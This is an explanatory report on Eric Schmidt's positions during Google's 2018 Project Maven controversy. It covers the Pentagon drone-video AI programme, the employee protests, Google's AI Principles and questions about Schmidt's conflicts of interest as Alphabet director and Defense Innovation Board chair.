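# Eric Schmidt and the 2018 Google Project Maven controversy

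## What was Project Maven, and what posts did Schmidt hold?

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning to military intelligence. It began in April 2017 by analysing drone video. Google joined as a subcontractor that September, and in the spring of 2018 thousands of its employees protested. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, sat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while chairing the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon on technology.

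### More video than analysts could watch

During a decade and a half of war in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Pentagon raced to buy drones with high-resolution cameras, and the analysts at home could not keep up. Gregory Allen (2017), then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day. A team working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of it, and nobody looked at most of the footage. Analysts counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who directed Maven, said that such mundane tasks took up 80 percent of their time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017).

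Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up the Maven team on 26 April 2017. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), first tasked the team with helping to "augment or automate" the handling of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The software was to detect and classify objects and alert the analyst. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who led the team, said its immediate focus was 38 classes of object. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

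The method was standard for computer vision at the time, though new to the Pentagon. People first labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the initial training sets, with a goal of a million by the end of January 2018. A neural network (a program with many adjustable internal weights) learned from these examples to recognise the same kinds of object in new footage. The examples had to be varied because altitude, viewing angle and image resolution all change how a truck looks from the air. The team had to build its own computing clusters, since existing military systems could not handle the training. Analysts with experience of the ISIS campaign tried early versions and reported faults, which the developers corrected. By Allen's account, the first algorithms reached analysts on real drone missions in early December 2017, just over six months after the start, and the programme cost about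 $70 million.

### The dispute over "non-offensive" work

A Google spokesperson defended the company's work on Maven, telling Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The company added that the military would use it on unclassified data, and that the software was TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit Google already gave away free. The Pentagon made a similar argument. General Steve Wilson, vice chief of staff of the Air Force, said of Maven that "it's not using machines in a targeting function", according to Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018).

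Critics could accept all of this and still object, because they were concerned with what the military did once an analyst had confirmed an object. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that the work was meant to help analysts "better target bombing strikes" against ISIS, and that the Pentagon had already acknowledged that intelligence analysts used Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East. Even Allen, who admired the programme, wrote that although the stakes are low when software counts cars, drone surveillance can also help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked directly.

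Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, debated the contract with Meredith Whittaker, a Google AI researcher and a leader of the protest. They held three sessions in one day so that staff in different time zones could watch. Greene argued that Maven was not for offensive purposes. Whittaker replied that it was hard to draw a line on how the military would use the technology, according to the New York Times account in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018).

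Paul Scharre, a former Army ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, offered a partial defence in an interview with Harshaw (2018), in *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn’t Here Yet*. He said the public associates drones with strikes, but most of the time they only watch, follow people and map terrorist networks. This is a useful correction about how drones are used, but it does less to answer the critics, since such maps are among the things a military consults when deciding whom to strike. "Non-offensive" was a fair description of the software's own task, but it did not settle how the results would be used. Greene (2018) came close to conceding this in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*: "We can not control all downstream uses of our technology."

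### Contract, protest and withdrawal

Google won an 18-month subcontract for part of the work in September 2017. The main contractor was ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia, which kept Google's name out of public view. The contract was small, at a reported $9 million, but *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* (Bergen, 2018) reports that Google's cloud executives saw it as a way into larger defence business. Internal emails showed that executives expected far more money to follow. Bergen reports that they expected a deal worth over $250 million, while The Intercept puts the figure at $250 million a year.

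Many employees learned of the contract only in late February 2018, when word of it spread on an internal mailing list. On 6 March, the technology site Gizmodo reported the contract in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018).

A protest letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public on 4 April. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," its signers wrote, and they made two demands, which The Washington Times (2018) quoted:

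- that Google cancel its work on Project Maven;
- that it "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology.

The second demand went much further than the first because it would have bound the company on every future contract. More than 700 academics later supported the employees in their own letter and asked Google and Alphabet to renounce military technology altogether.

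Greene replied at a staff meeting on 11 April. According to Defense One, she said that Google was drafting ethical principles for the use of its technology, and she reportedly regretted that it had signed the Maven contract without them. Google would not commit to further work on Maven or anything similar until the principles were in place. She repeated that the company would not build weapons, but she did not define "weapons".

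Published counts of the letter's signers vary because it stayed open for signatures and each outlet reported that day's total. The count was more than 3,100 on 4 April, though Fortune still wrote "more than 3,000" on 13 April. It was nearly 4,000 by mid-May and more than 4,000 by early June. In early April a Google spokesman said that most of the signatures dated from before the company had had a chance to explain the project, according to the New York Times extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. That may well have been true when he said it, but some 900 more people signed in the following weeks, while Greene and others held several sessions to explain and debate the contract.

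About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018), which broke the news in mid-May, called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some who left thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work with potentially lethal results, or that Google should stay out of military work entirely. Others complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. A few had further grievances, including Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) later reported "dozens" of resignations, but no other account supports that figure, so "about a dozen" is safer.

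Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that on 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". According to people who attended, she said the backlash had been bad for the company, which is a commercial reason and does not amount to agreement with the protesters. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) carried the same account. Accounts conflict on how much she conceded. One of the protesters wrote in a celebratory email to the signers that Google would not pursue "similar" Pentagon contracts. The Intercept's sources said that the company had made no commitment to refuse other military work on AI, and Google was still competing for JEDI, the Pentagon's planned cloud-computing contract.

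### The AI Principles of June 2018

Six days later, on 7 June, Google published its AI Principles. They consist of seven objectives and a list of exclusions. Under the objectives, AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses that fit the other six. Google also named four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

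- technologies likely to cause overall harm, where a "material risk" of harm is acceptable only if the benefits substantially outweigh it;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- anything meant for a purpose that breaches human rights or the generally recognised rules of international law.

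Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Google did not fully meet either of the employees' demands. It did not cancel the contract. Greene wrote the same day that "Google Cloud honors its contracts", and the work was to continue until the contract ended. Google did adopt a public policy, but it was narrower than the ban on "warfare technology" the employees had asked for, which would plainly have covered Maven. The policy banned technologies whose principal purpose is injury, and this may not have covered Maven because the software's immediate purpose was to sort video. Greene wrote that Google would fulfil its remaining obligations in a way consistent with the principles, which suggests that the company did not regard the work as forbidden. Much therefore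 depended on the interpretation of terms such as "principal purpose" and "overall harm", which Google kept under its own control. It also kept the power to rewrite the list, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons.

### Schmidt's posts during the dispute

Schmidt was executive chairman of Google and then of Alphabet from April 2011 until January 2018, according to Alphabet. Some reports, including Flatley and Bergen's *Alphabet's Schmidt Says AI Good for Defense as Googlers Disagree*, say he left the post in December 2017. The dates differ because Alphabet announced the change on 21 December, but it took effect at the next regular board meeting, in January, as Reuters reported in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt to step down as executive chairman* (2017). He kept his seat on the board and became a technical adviser.

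He was thus executive chairman when Google took the Maven contract, and left that post some weeks before the public learned of it. There is no sign that his departure and the disclosure were connected. Alphabet gave no specific reason for the timing, but Android Police (2017) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had discussed the move internally for about a year, which would mean the discussions began before Maven existed.

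Schmidt's term as a director ended on 19 June 2019, when he did not seek re-election, and he left his post as adviser in 2020. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board from 2016, the year the Pentagon created it, to 2020. The two sets of posts therefore overlapped throughout Google's contract.

| Date | Google and Project Maven | Schmidt at Alphabet | Schmidt at the Defense Innovation Board |
|---|---|---|---|
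| September 2017 | Google wins the work | Executive chairman and director | Chairman |
| March to June 2018 | Press reports, employees' letter, decision not to renew, AI Principles | Director and technical adviser | Chairman |
| March 2019 | Contract ends | Director and technical adviser | Chairman |
| From 19 June 2019 | | Technical adviser only | Chairman |
| 2020 | | Leaves | Leaves |

The Defense Innovation Board only advises the military on adopting new technology. Defence officials are free to ignore its recommendations, and it does not award contracts or run programmes. Work's founding memo for Maven gives the board no role. Under the memo, the team reported to the deputy secretary, the under secretary for intelligence oversaw it, and a steering group drew its members from the armed services, the Joint Staff and the department's lawyers.

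The board's advice favored projects like Maven. Its members had told the Pentagon that superiority in AI would matter as much as nuclear weapons did in the 1940s. They also recommended working with experts from industry, The Intercept reported. Schmidt led the board while he was a director of a company that stood to gain from this advice. The Pentagon's safeguard was that he would recuse himself from matters in which he had a conflict of interest.

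## What did Schmidt say about the protests and Google's withdrawal?

Schmidt publicly praised Project Maven before and during the protests. He said far less about the protests, and does not appear ever to have said publicly whether the employees were right or whether Google should have kept the contract. He said conflict-of-interest rules kept him out of the matter. His other remarks from these years concern the programme, the technology industry and the Pentagon's failings as a customer. They give a fair idea of his views, though reporters sometimes read more into them than he had said.

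### The talk of November 2017

On 1 November 2017, Schmidt spoke at a conference on AI and security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He was still executive chairman of Alphabet, and the public did not yet know that Google was working on Maven. Paul Scharre interviewed him on stage and then took questions from the audience (transcript in CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017).

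Schmidt brought up Maven himself when Scharre asked how well the Pentagon was adopting AI. He said that service members "mostly watch things" all day and that people do this badly, citing studies in which human observers of unchanging scenes had error rates of about a third. A computer, he said, can watch a monotonous scene for a very long time and raise an alert when something changes. He called Maven "very clever" and gave two reasons for liking it. First, it was an intelligence application, so it "isn't life safety", since the software only makes a recommendation and its mistakes are tolerable. Second, the team trained it on open-source data, which he said is always more plentiful than secret data.

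The employees would later dispute the first of these reasons. A mistaken recommendation is harmless only if somebody catches it before acting on it. Schmidt addressed this risk while answering a different concern. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist in the audience, asked whether a vision system that replaced thousands of soldiers might become a single point of failure that an enemy could hack. He replied that a human should be "in the loop in anything involving kinetic activity", meaning the use of force, and said this was also the military's position.

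The last questioner asked about the proper relationship between large technology companies and the national security agencies. He believed the terms on which Google had bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, limited its work with those agencies. Schmidt said he did not remember the terms. He then described a general concern among technologists about "the military-industrial complex using their stuff to kill people incorrectly", and traced it to the Vietnam War and the founding of the technology industry. He neither argued against the concern nor said whether he shared it. He said that he and his colleagues on the Defense Innovation Board were at least trying to let the two sides communicate.

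This was his plainest explanation of why technologists hesitate to work for the military, and it came four months before the dispute at Google became public. The word "incorrectly" makes the concern narrower than the one in the employees' letter. Better software and human checks can reduce the risk that the military will kill the wrong people, but the signers wanted Google out of the business of war, so more accurate strikes would not have satisfied them. Schmidt may not have chosen the word carefully, since he added that he did not know how else to say it.

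In late 2017, Schmidt also expected entrepreneurs to found new companies "more in alignment with the mission and values of the military". He called DIUx, a Pentagon unit that worked with small technology firms, a good example. He did not present companies like Google as the most likely suppliers, and said he could not suggest Alphabet's products inside the military and never would. He did not mention that Google was already working on Project Maven, which he had just praised. He later said he learned of the contract from the press.

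### The House hearing of 17 April 2018

Thirteen days after the employees' letter became public, Schmidt testified before the House Armed Services Committee. The other witness was Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering. The public session lasted about two hours and was mostly about how slowly the Pentagon buys software and how badly it treats its programmers. Schmidt summed up by saying that the military has "fantastic people who are trapped in a very bad system".

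Schmidt and the committee's chairman gave different accounts of the capacity in which he testified, but by either account he was not speaking for Google. In his written statement, Schmidt said he was testifying as "an interested citizen", not as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board or as a director of Alphabet. The committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, told members that Schmidt was there only in his capacity with the Defense Innovation Board, according to the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019).

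Schmidt's written statement, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018), contains his strongest endorsement of Maven, which he called "the most successful DoD effort to deliver AI to date". He argued that most of the Pentagon's work on AI was basic research that seldom reached soldiers, and that the department gathered large quantities of data but took few steps to label or structure them. Maven's team had done that work and put a system in front of analysts. To become "AI-ready", he wrote, the department "must continue down the pathway that Project Maven paved" and lay a foundation on which similar projects could flourish.

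Schmidt wanted a central AI office, which his board had proposed 18 months earlier. The office would adapt existing commercial technology modestly to military problems and leave the armed services to run the projects. He also wrote that the military should develop AI within an "appropriate, ethical, and responsible framework", but he did not say there what it would forbid. Because the plan relied on commercial technology, it also depended on the willingness of commercial engineers, and two members of the committee asked him about that.

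Elise Stefanik, a Republican from New York, said that some technology companies had expressed reluctance to work with the Pentagon. She acknowledged that Schmidt was not representing Google, but mentioned news reports of its employees' concerns about Maven. "How do we overcome this skepticism?" she asked.

Schmidt replied that because of his role in both organisations he had been "deliberately kept out of the particulars" and could not answer the Maven questions. Speaking about the industry as a whole, he thought companies would agree on principles for AI, covering "what is appropriate use, what is not", and that the leading firms would reach some kind of consensus. He expected this to take a little while and then inform how Griffin's staff would "leverage, work with, work against, what have you". He called all this "a matter of speculation".

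Schmidt's written praise for Maven and his refusal to discuss it are compatible if the recusal covered only Google's part in the programme. Still, the committee learned what he thought of Maven's merits but not what he thought of the objections to it. When Stefanik asked how to overcome the employees' scepticism, Schmidt described a process in which companies would set limits and the Pentagon would adjust. He did not say that the employees were mistaken or suggest how to persuade them.

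The prediction was safe for Google, because Greene had told staff six days earlier that the company was drafting ethical principles. Predicting that the whole industry would agree was bolder. Schmidt had been less open to limits in November, when a State Department official asked how willing Alphabet and its rivals would be to work with the government on constraints. He replied by asking why anyone would want to limit the technology, according to CNAS, and later warned against "premature regulation". The two answers do not conflict, because in April he was talking about rules that companies would write for themselves.

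Thornberry returned to the subject at the end of the session. He remarked that small businesses find the Pentagon a difficult customer, noted that Schmidt had "a foot in both camps", and asked whether the information technology industry was reluctant to do business with the department. Schmidt said there was "a general interest" in such business, along with a general fear that "the overhead costs will kill the startup". He thought that a few companies that had served the military and become hugely successful would encourage others, because venture capital is "a hits business".

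Schmidt did not mention ethical objections, the only kind of reluctance then in the news, although five months earlier he had attributed technologists' wariness to Vietnam and the fear of wrongful killing. He may have focused on small firms because of Thornberry's opening remark, and the cost of complying with procurement rules was a real complaint that Griffin shared. But Thornberry had asked about the industry, which included companies like Google that could afford to comply.

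### The remark on "offensive purposes"

Schmidt's best-known statement from the hearing, that AI "will be useful for defensive and perhaps offensive purposes as well", was not about the protests. Flatley and Bergen opened their Bloomberg report that day with the thousands of Google employees who wanted an end to military deals, wrote that Schmidt "disagrees", and then quoted the statement. In that order, it looks like a rebuke to the employees.

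The transcript shows a different context. James Langevin, a Democrat from Rhode Island, had asked which of the board's recommendations was the most urgent and whether the Pentagon had adopted it. Schmidt chose the proposed AI centre, which he said had gained the most traction. He described AI as a long-term technology with defensive and perhaps offensive uses, said the proposal was under review, and recommended that the Pentagon work with one or more universities on it. Neither man mentioned Google, Maven or the employees. Stefanik first raised them later in the session.

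Flatley and Bergen did report that Schmidt was endorsing the AI centre and that he declined to address the protests directly, so a careful reader could have worked this out. They were probably also right that he disagreed with the signers about military AI in general. The signers wanted a promise never to build warfare technology, while he spoke of offensive uses without apparent objection. His written praise of Maven is better evidence of the disagreement than the quotation, because it concerns the programme the employees were protesting against.

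The same article quoted him as welcoming anything that made it easier for companies to work with the government. He was answering Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington state, who had asked what return private companies would see from Pentagon investment in their technology. Schmidt said that a military programme "has to be looked at on a cost-benefit basis by that company". This is the closest he came at the hearing to saying how a company should decide whether to take such work. He left the decision to the company and did not imply a patriotic duty to accept. Greene's reported reason for ending the contract six weeks later, that the backlash had hurt Google, would fit the same test, though Schmidt himself did not apply it to Maven.

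### From the withdrawal to the panel of November 2019

Schmidt seems never to have attacked Google's withdrawal from Maven openly, as others who supported the programme did. Robert Work, who had founded Maven as deputy secretary of defence, criticised the decision at a conference on 26 June 2018. According to The Washington Times (2018), he said the employees worried that their work might take lives, then asked, "But what if it saves American lives?" Work later served as Schmidt's vice chair on the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary federal body that advised on AI and defence.

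Schmidt did defend employee protest in general. In a 2019 interview with the BBC's Newsnight programme, shortly before he left Alphabet's board, he said that the protests at Google showed "our culture at work". According to the BBC's *Ex-Google boss defends multiple controversies*, he added that the company was "famously empowering of its employees and we want to hear from them". He was discussing the walkout of November 2018 rather than the Maven protests. In the walkout, staff around the world protested over the treatment of women and a $90 million severance payment to an executive accused of sexual harassment. His praise for the company's openness to protest also doesn't show whether he thought it should have given way.

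In November 2019, the commission that Schmidt chaired hosted a conference where he shared a stage with Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven. Shanahan by then led the Joint AI Center, the kind of central office that Schmidt's board had proposed. According to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon*, Schmidt said that his objective was "to put to bed this notion" that Silicon Valley would not work with the military, and that both small and large companies had already shown otherwise.

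That claim about companies was correct, but it did not address the employees' objection. A company can sign a defence contract that many of its staff oppose, as Google had done in 2017.

Explaining the withdrawal, Walker said Google had decided "to press the reset button" until it could develop its own AI principles and review processes. He said the decision concerned "a discrete contract" and was not a broader statement about working with the Pentagon. He listed current work with Shanahan's centre on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and research for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI less brittle and countering deepfakes. Google still would not work on weapons, partly, Walker said, because it recognised "the limits of our experience in that area".

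Calling it a reset has some support, since Greene had put further commitments on hold until the principles were ready. But Google published them nine months before the contract ran out and still let it lapse. The damage from the backlash explains that decision, while a pause to write rules does not. Walker had better support for saying that Google had not turned away from defence. By 2026 it had a new AI contract with the Pentagon, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that employees now appeared to have limited leverage.

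Shanahan showed no bitterness toward Google, which he said had worked to the end of the contract and delivered products that pleased the Pentagon. He blamed the dispute mainly on secrecy. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said, adding that transparency might be the biggest lesson. He said the government had been willing to talk, but Google's initial reluctance to discuss its role led the public to misunderstand it. He insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project", though Breaking Defense pointed out that the analysis could find targets for other forces to strike. He called the episode "a canary in a coal mine" and said it would have happened to another company sooner or later. He was relieved that it had not happened on the verge of a crisis.

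Schmidt also thought the tension between technology companies and the Pentagon predated Maven. He cited Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, the dispute over Apple's encryption, and the different speeds at which companies and the Pentagon work. The trade publication Defense Daily reported that he called the relationship "a little frayed". He said that some technology workers saw "no compelling reason" to work with the Defense Department, and that the Pentagon did not make it easy for those who did.

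Secrecy made matters worse, but it cannot fully explain the protests. People kept signing the letter after Google had begun to explain the project, and its central claim was moral, so a better description of the software would not have answered it. Google's staff were also divided, which the protesters' accounts tend to leave out. Shanahan said that some of the Google engineers on Maven felt "a little bit ostracized" because colleagues criticised them for working with the military.

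### "I would have certainly had an opinion"

Schmidt came closest to judging the protests and Google's withdrawal in the spring of 2020, after he had left Alphabet's board and more than a year after the contract ended. He told reporters that he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue Maven but played no part in its choice of Google, according to The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020). Conflict-of-interest rules had made him avoid discussions of the project, but he wished he could have weighed in: "I would have certainly had an opinion."

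The article does not record what the opinion was, but it is reasonable to infer from the context that he opposed the withdrawal. He had promoted the programme, and he said in the same interview that the goal should be to have as many software companies as possible supplying the military with everything from email to weapons systems. Google's AI Principles ruled out weapons, so he wanted the industry to go further than his former company was then willing to go. Still, he could have supported the programme and also thought that a company facing a revolt over a $9 million contract should let it go.

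Jack Poulson, who protested against Schmidt's military work and later left Google, told the newspaper that Schmidt "has very different goals and values than the engineers at his company". Poulson generalized too much about the engineers, given what Shanahan had said about those who worked on Maven.

In later public appearances Schmidt spoke at length about military AI but said little about Google's part in it. In July 2020, at the Brookings Institution's online event *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era*, Work said the Pentagon had started with computer vision in Maven. The transcript shows that Schmidt, who spoke next, took up Work's point about "algorithmic warfare" and discussed how enemies might attack each other's algorithms. Earlier in the event he had rejected the common view that the government cannot hire technologists because companies pay more. He said many of them are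 patriotic and want to serve, but lack a programme that makes sense to them. As in his reply to Thornberry, he treated the obstacle as practical.

Schmidt did voice doubts about AI in war. In an interview about *The Age of AI*, the book he wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, he said that AI systems were not reliable or predictable enough, and that AI was likely to make future wars significantly deadlier, partly through targeting. He added that democracies were in their current predicament because they "let the tech companies, including the ones I've been associated with", do roughly what they thought best, according to The Washington Post's *Digital Transformation of the Military*. The Maven protesters might have agreed with much of this, but he proposed talks between rival powers and wider public discussion of AI, and did not suggest that engineers should refuse the work.

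At a May 2023 event recorded in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), Schmidt said he "knew very little about the military and didn't particularly care for it" when the Pentagon first asked him to lead the Defense Innovation Board. He said he had since fallen "very much in love with the people in the military", though he disliked most of the rest of what they do, and had committed himself to helping military leaders fix the institution's internal processes.

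## Did Schmidt's two roles conflict?

Schmidt's two roles conflicted in the ordinary sense of the word. While he was a director of Google's parent company and owned a large stake in it, he advised the Pentagon to buy more of what Google sold. A recusal rule kept him away from Google's dealings with the military but left him free to give that advice. No public evidence shows that he helped Google win the Maven contract.

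### The recusal rule

After the House hearing of 17 April 2018, Schmidt told a reporter that he was "not allowed to be briefed" on any Google or Alphabet business that involved the Defense Department. Google and the Pentagon had agreed on this rule early, according to Defense One's *Eric Schmidt Didn’t Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project*. His emails and other communications were carefully screened. He said he did not know that Alphabet was working on Maven "until I read about it in the press".

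The article opens with the stronger claim that Schmidt was still unaware of Google's role when employees signed their letter in April. He does not say this in the quoted remarks, and it would be surprising if true, since Gizmodo had reported the contract on 6 March.

If his account is right, the rule kept him from knowing for about six months that his own company was working on a programme he was praising in public. That is plausible, because the contract was tiny by Google's standards. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a ProPublica and Fortune investigation, cited a person close to the Defense Innovation Board who also said Schmidt had not known. However, both accounts come from Schmidt's side. In 2020, Google and the Pentagon declined to comment when The New York Times asked about his work.

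The official transcript of that day's hearing lists Schmidt as the board's chairman, although he had described himself as a private citizen. His written statement also drew on the board's visits and repeated its recommendations. His financial interests were the same in either capacity, so the distinction made little difference to the conflict.

The law defines a conflict of interest more narrowly than everyday usage does. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) explained in a letter to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, that members of the Pentagon's advisory boards count as special government employees. They must disqualify themselves from "particular matters" that may affect their disclosed financial interests, and breaking the criminal statute on such conflicts can bring up to five years in prison. Federal ethics rules define a particular matter as one focused on specific parties or a distinct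 group of them, such as a contract. Broad policy usually does not count. Schmidt could therefore probably urge the whole department to adopt cloud computing, as long as he had no part in choosing the supplier.

### Advice that enlarged Google's market

The board presented eleven interim recommendations at its first meeting, in October 2016, as Pellerin (2016), in *Defense Innovation Board Makes Interim Recommendations*, reported. It voted on them on 9 January 2017. Two of them bore directly on Google's business, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017):

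- Recommendation 5 called for the AI centre that Schmidt later promoted to Congress.
- Recommendation 10 called for a rapid move to "current industry standards such as cloud computing", with abundant computing power and bandwidth.

Both passed unanimously. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) list Schmidt and Milo Medin, a Google executive, among the ten voting members, and mention no recusal by either. In the discussion of AI, Schmidt said that the board had seen many soldiers and airmen "busy watching things", a job he thought computers did better. More than three months later, the Pentagon set up Maven to have computers do much the same job with drone video.

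Google sold cloud computing and was a leading developer of AI, so it stood to gain if the Pentagon followed this advice. Its competitors also stood to gain, which is a fair defence. That defence is weaker if only a few companies could do the work, because the advice would then be less neutral than advice that favoured the whole industry, especially since Schmidt was a director of one of those companies. Bandler and colleagues reported that Chris Lynch, the official who came to lead the Pentagon's cloud project, wanted a single cloud for the whole department and believed that only Amazon, Microsoft and Google could supply it.

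Schmidt's advice may still have been good. The Pentagon had 2,215 data centres running on a jumble of systems, and Michael Griffin, its head of research and engineering, told the House Armed Services Committee that he strongly agreed with Schmidt's diagnosis. But the Pentagon could have heard the same advice from someone without a stake in a supplier.

### JEDI

The limits of the rule are clearest in the case of JEDI, the Pentagon's planned cloud contract. At a private lunch in June 2017, Schmidt warned the defence secretary, James Mattis, that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months. "They're at your heels," he said, according to Bandler and colleagues. He also recommended that the department embrace cloud computing. That August, Mattis toured technology companies on the West Coast, and Google's leaders spent half a day telling him about their own move to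 the cloud, Defense One reported.

On 13 September 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary (not the general of the same surname who ran Maven), set up a steering group to oversee an effort to speed up the Pentagon's move to the cloud. Its members included Lynch and Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, according to Nextgov. Marcuse worked for the Pentagon at the time but had moved to Google by 2020.

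The published text of the board's Recommendation 10 mentions neither a single contract nor a single provider, although Defense One read the board's advice as a call for one giant contract. Schmidt went further in his written testimony, arguing that any military without "enterprise-wide cloud computing isn't serious about winning future conflicts" and praising the Pentagon's decision to adopt the cloud across the department. A department-wide cloud would still have allowed for several suppliers.

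On the day he submitted that testimony, he told Defense One about "some sort of cloud contract" that he "was specifically excluded from even being aware of on both sides". He had learned its name only the day before, when somebody mentioned it by accident. His testimony and this remark are compatible if he knew the policy but not the details of the procurement. But the exclusion achieved little, because he was urging Congress to support a policy whose largest contract his company was preparing to bid for.

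Google withdrew in October 2018 without submitting that bid. It objected to the plan for a single winner and said it was unsure the work would fit its AI Principles, Fortune (2018) reported. According to Bergen, Google had been unlikely to win even before the employees' protests. Microsoft won the contract a year later. If anyone tried to shape JEDI to suit Google, the attempt failed, and the losing bidders complained of favouritism toward Amazon.

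The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) found that the decision to use one supplier was lawful and reasonable. It also covered allegations of ethical misconduct against seven current or former officials and found that two had broken the rules. Schmidt was not one of the seven, but this does not clear him, because the allegations mostly concerned officials with ties to Amazon and the investigators were not examining his conduct.

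Google later competed for JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, as TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally* reported. Schmidt had left both posts by then.

### The ethics officer's complaint

The most serious criticism came from inside the Pentagon. Roma Laster, a former Marine, was the official responsible for making sure the board's members followed the rules. She wrote a memo about a briefing at which Schmidt had asked which cloud provider a data project used. When he was told it was Amazon, he asked whether the team had considered others. Bandler and colleagues reported that Laster flagged this as a "point of concern", given Schmidt's position at a major cloud provider.

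It is a natural question for a technology adviser to ask, but a service member might well have taken it as a hint because Schmidt had direct access to the defence secretary. Nobody has reported that the project changed supplier as a result. The incident does expose a gap in the rule as Schmidt described it, which was meant to keep him from learning about Google's defence business but did not stop him from learning about a rival's.

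Laster also worried about access. Three people told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt had asked Mattis for freedom to travel as he liked. Bandler and colleagues reported that Mattis let board members go anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programmes. Current and former officials called such access unheard of for directors of companies that sell to the government. The Pentagon denied that Mattis had widened Schmidt's privileges, which it said were "no more and no less" than under the previous secretary. This denial does not explain why a supplier's director should have had such access.

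When Laster asked how to apply the travel directive, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, according to a grievance she later filed. She wrote that her boss told her Schmidt "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". The Pentagon removed her from her work with the board in November 2017 and denied the grievance. A former official said she lost the post because she insisted on the rules, while one of Schmidt's Silicon Valley supporters saw a bureaucracy using rules to obstruct progress. Marcuse, who had worked closely with Schmidt on the board but was by then a Google employee, told The New York Times that Schmidt was "scrupulous and diligent" about avoiding conflicts.

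### Shares and start-ups

The New York Times reported that Schmidt held $5.3 billion in Alphabet shares in May 2020, nearly a year after he left the company's board. *Eric Schmidt Inc*, published in June 2023 by the Bull Moose Project, a partisan advocacy group, cited a securities filing and put his holding at about $11.5 billion, including shares owned by a family trust and his foundations. The two figures may not cover the same holdings, so comparing them doesn't reliably show whether he had bought or sold shares.

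A $9 million contract could not noticeably affect a fortune of that size, but a lasting place for Google in the Pentagon's technology budget, then $38 billion a year, might have affected it. His broad advice was therefore a more serious financial conflict than Maven itself, yet the recusal rule did not cover that advice.

Schmidt's start-up investments raised a different problem, because a rule about Google did not cover them. He invested in Rebellion Defense, a company that analysed drone video, about a month after leaving Alphabet's board in 2019, while he still chaired the Defense Innovation Board. He also joined the company's board. Its chief executive, Lynch, had led the JEDI effort. Lynch said Schmidt advised the company only on hiring and growth, and Schmidt said he had not urged the Pentagon to buy its products.

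Warren cited press reports that the Air Force had selected Rebellion for contracts worth "up to $950 million". That figure was a ceiling, and the Bull Moose Project, a critic of Schmidt, counted at least $1.8 million in Defense Department contracts by 2023. Warren also named Duality Technologies, an encryption company in which Schmidt's venture capital firm had invested. Duality won work from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Warren wrote of an "appearance" of influence-peddling, but much of her letter consists of questions, including whether Schmidt had received any waivers from the ethics rules.

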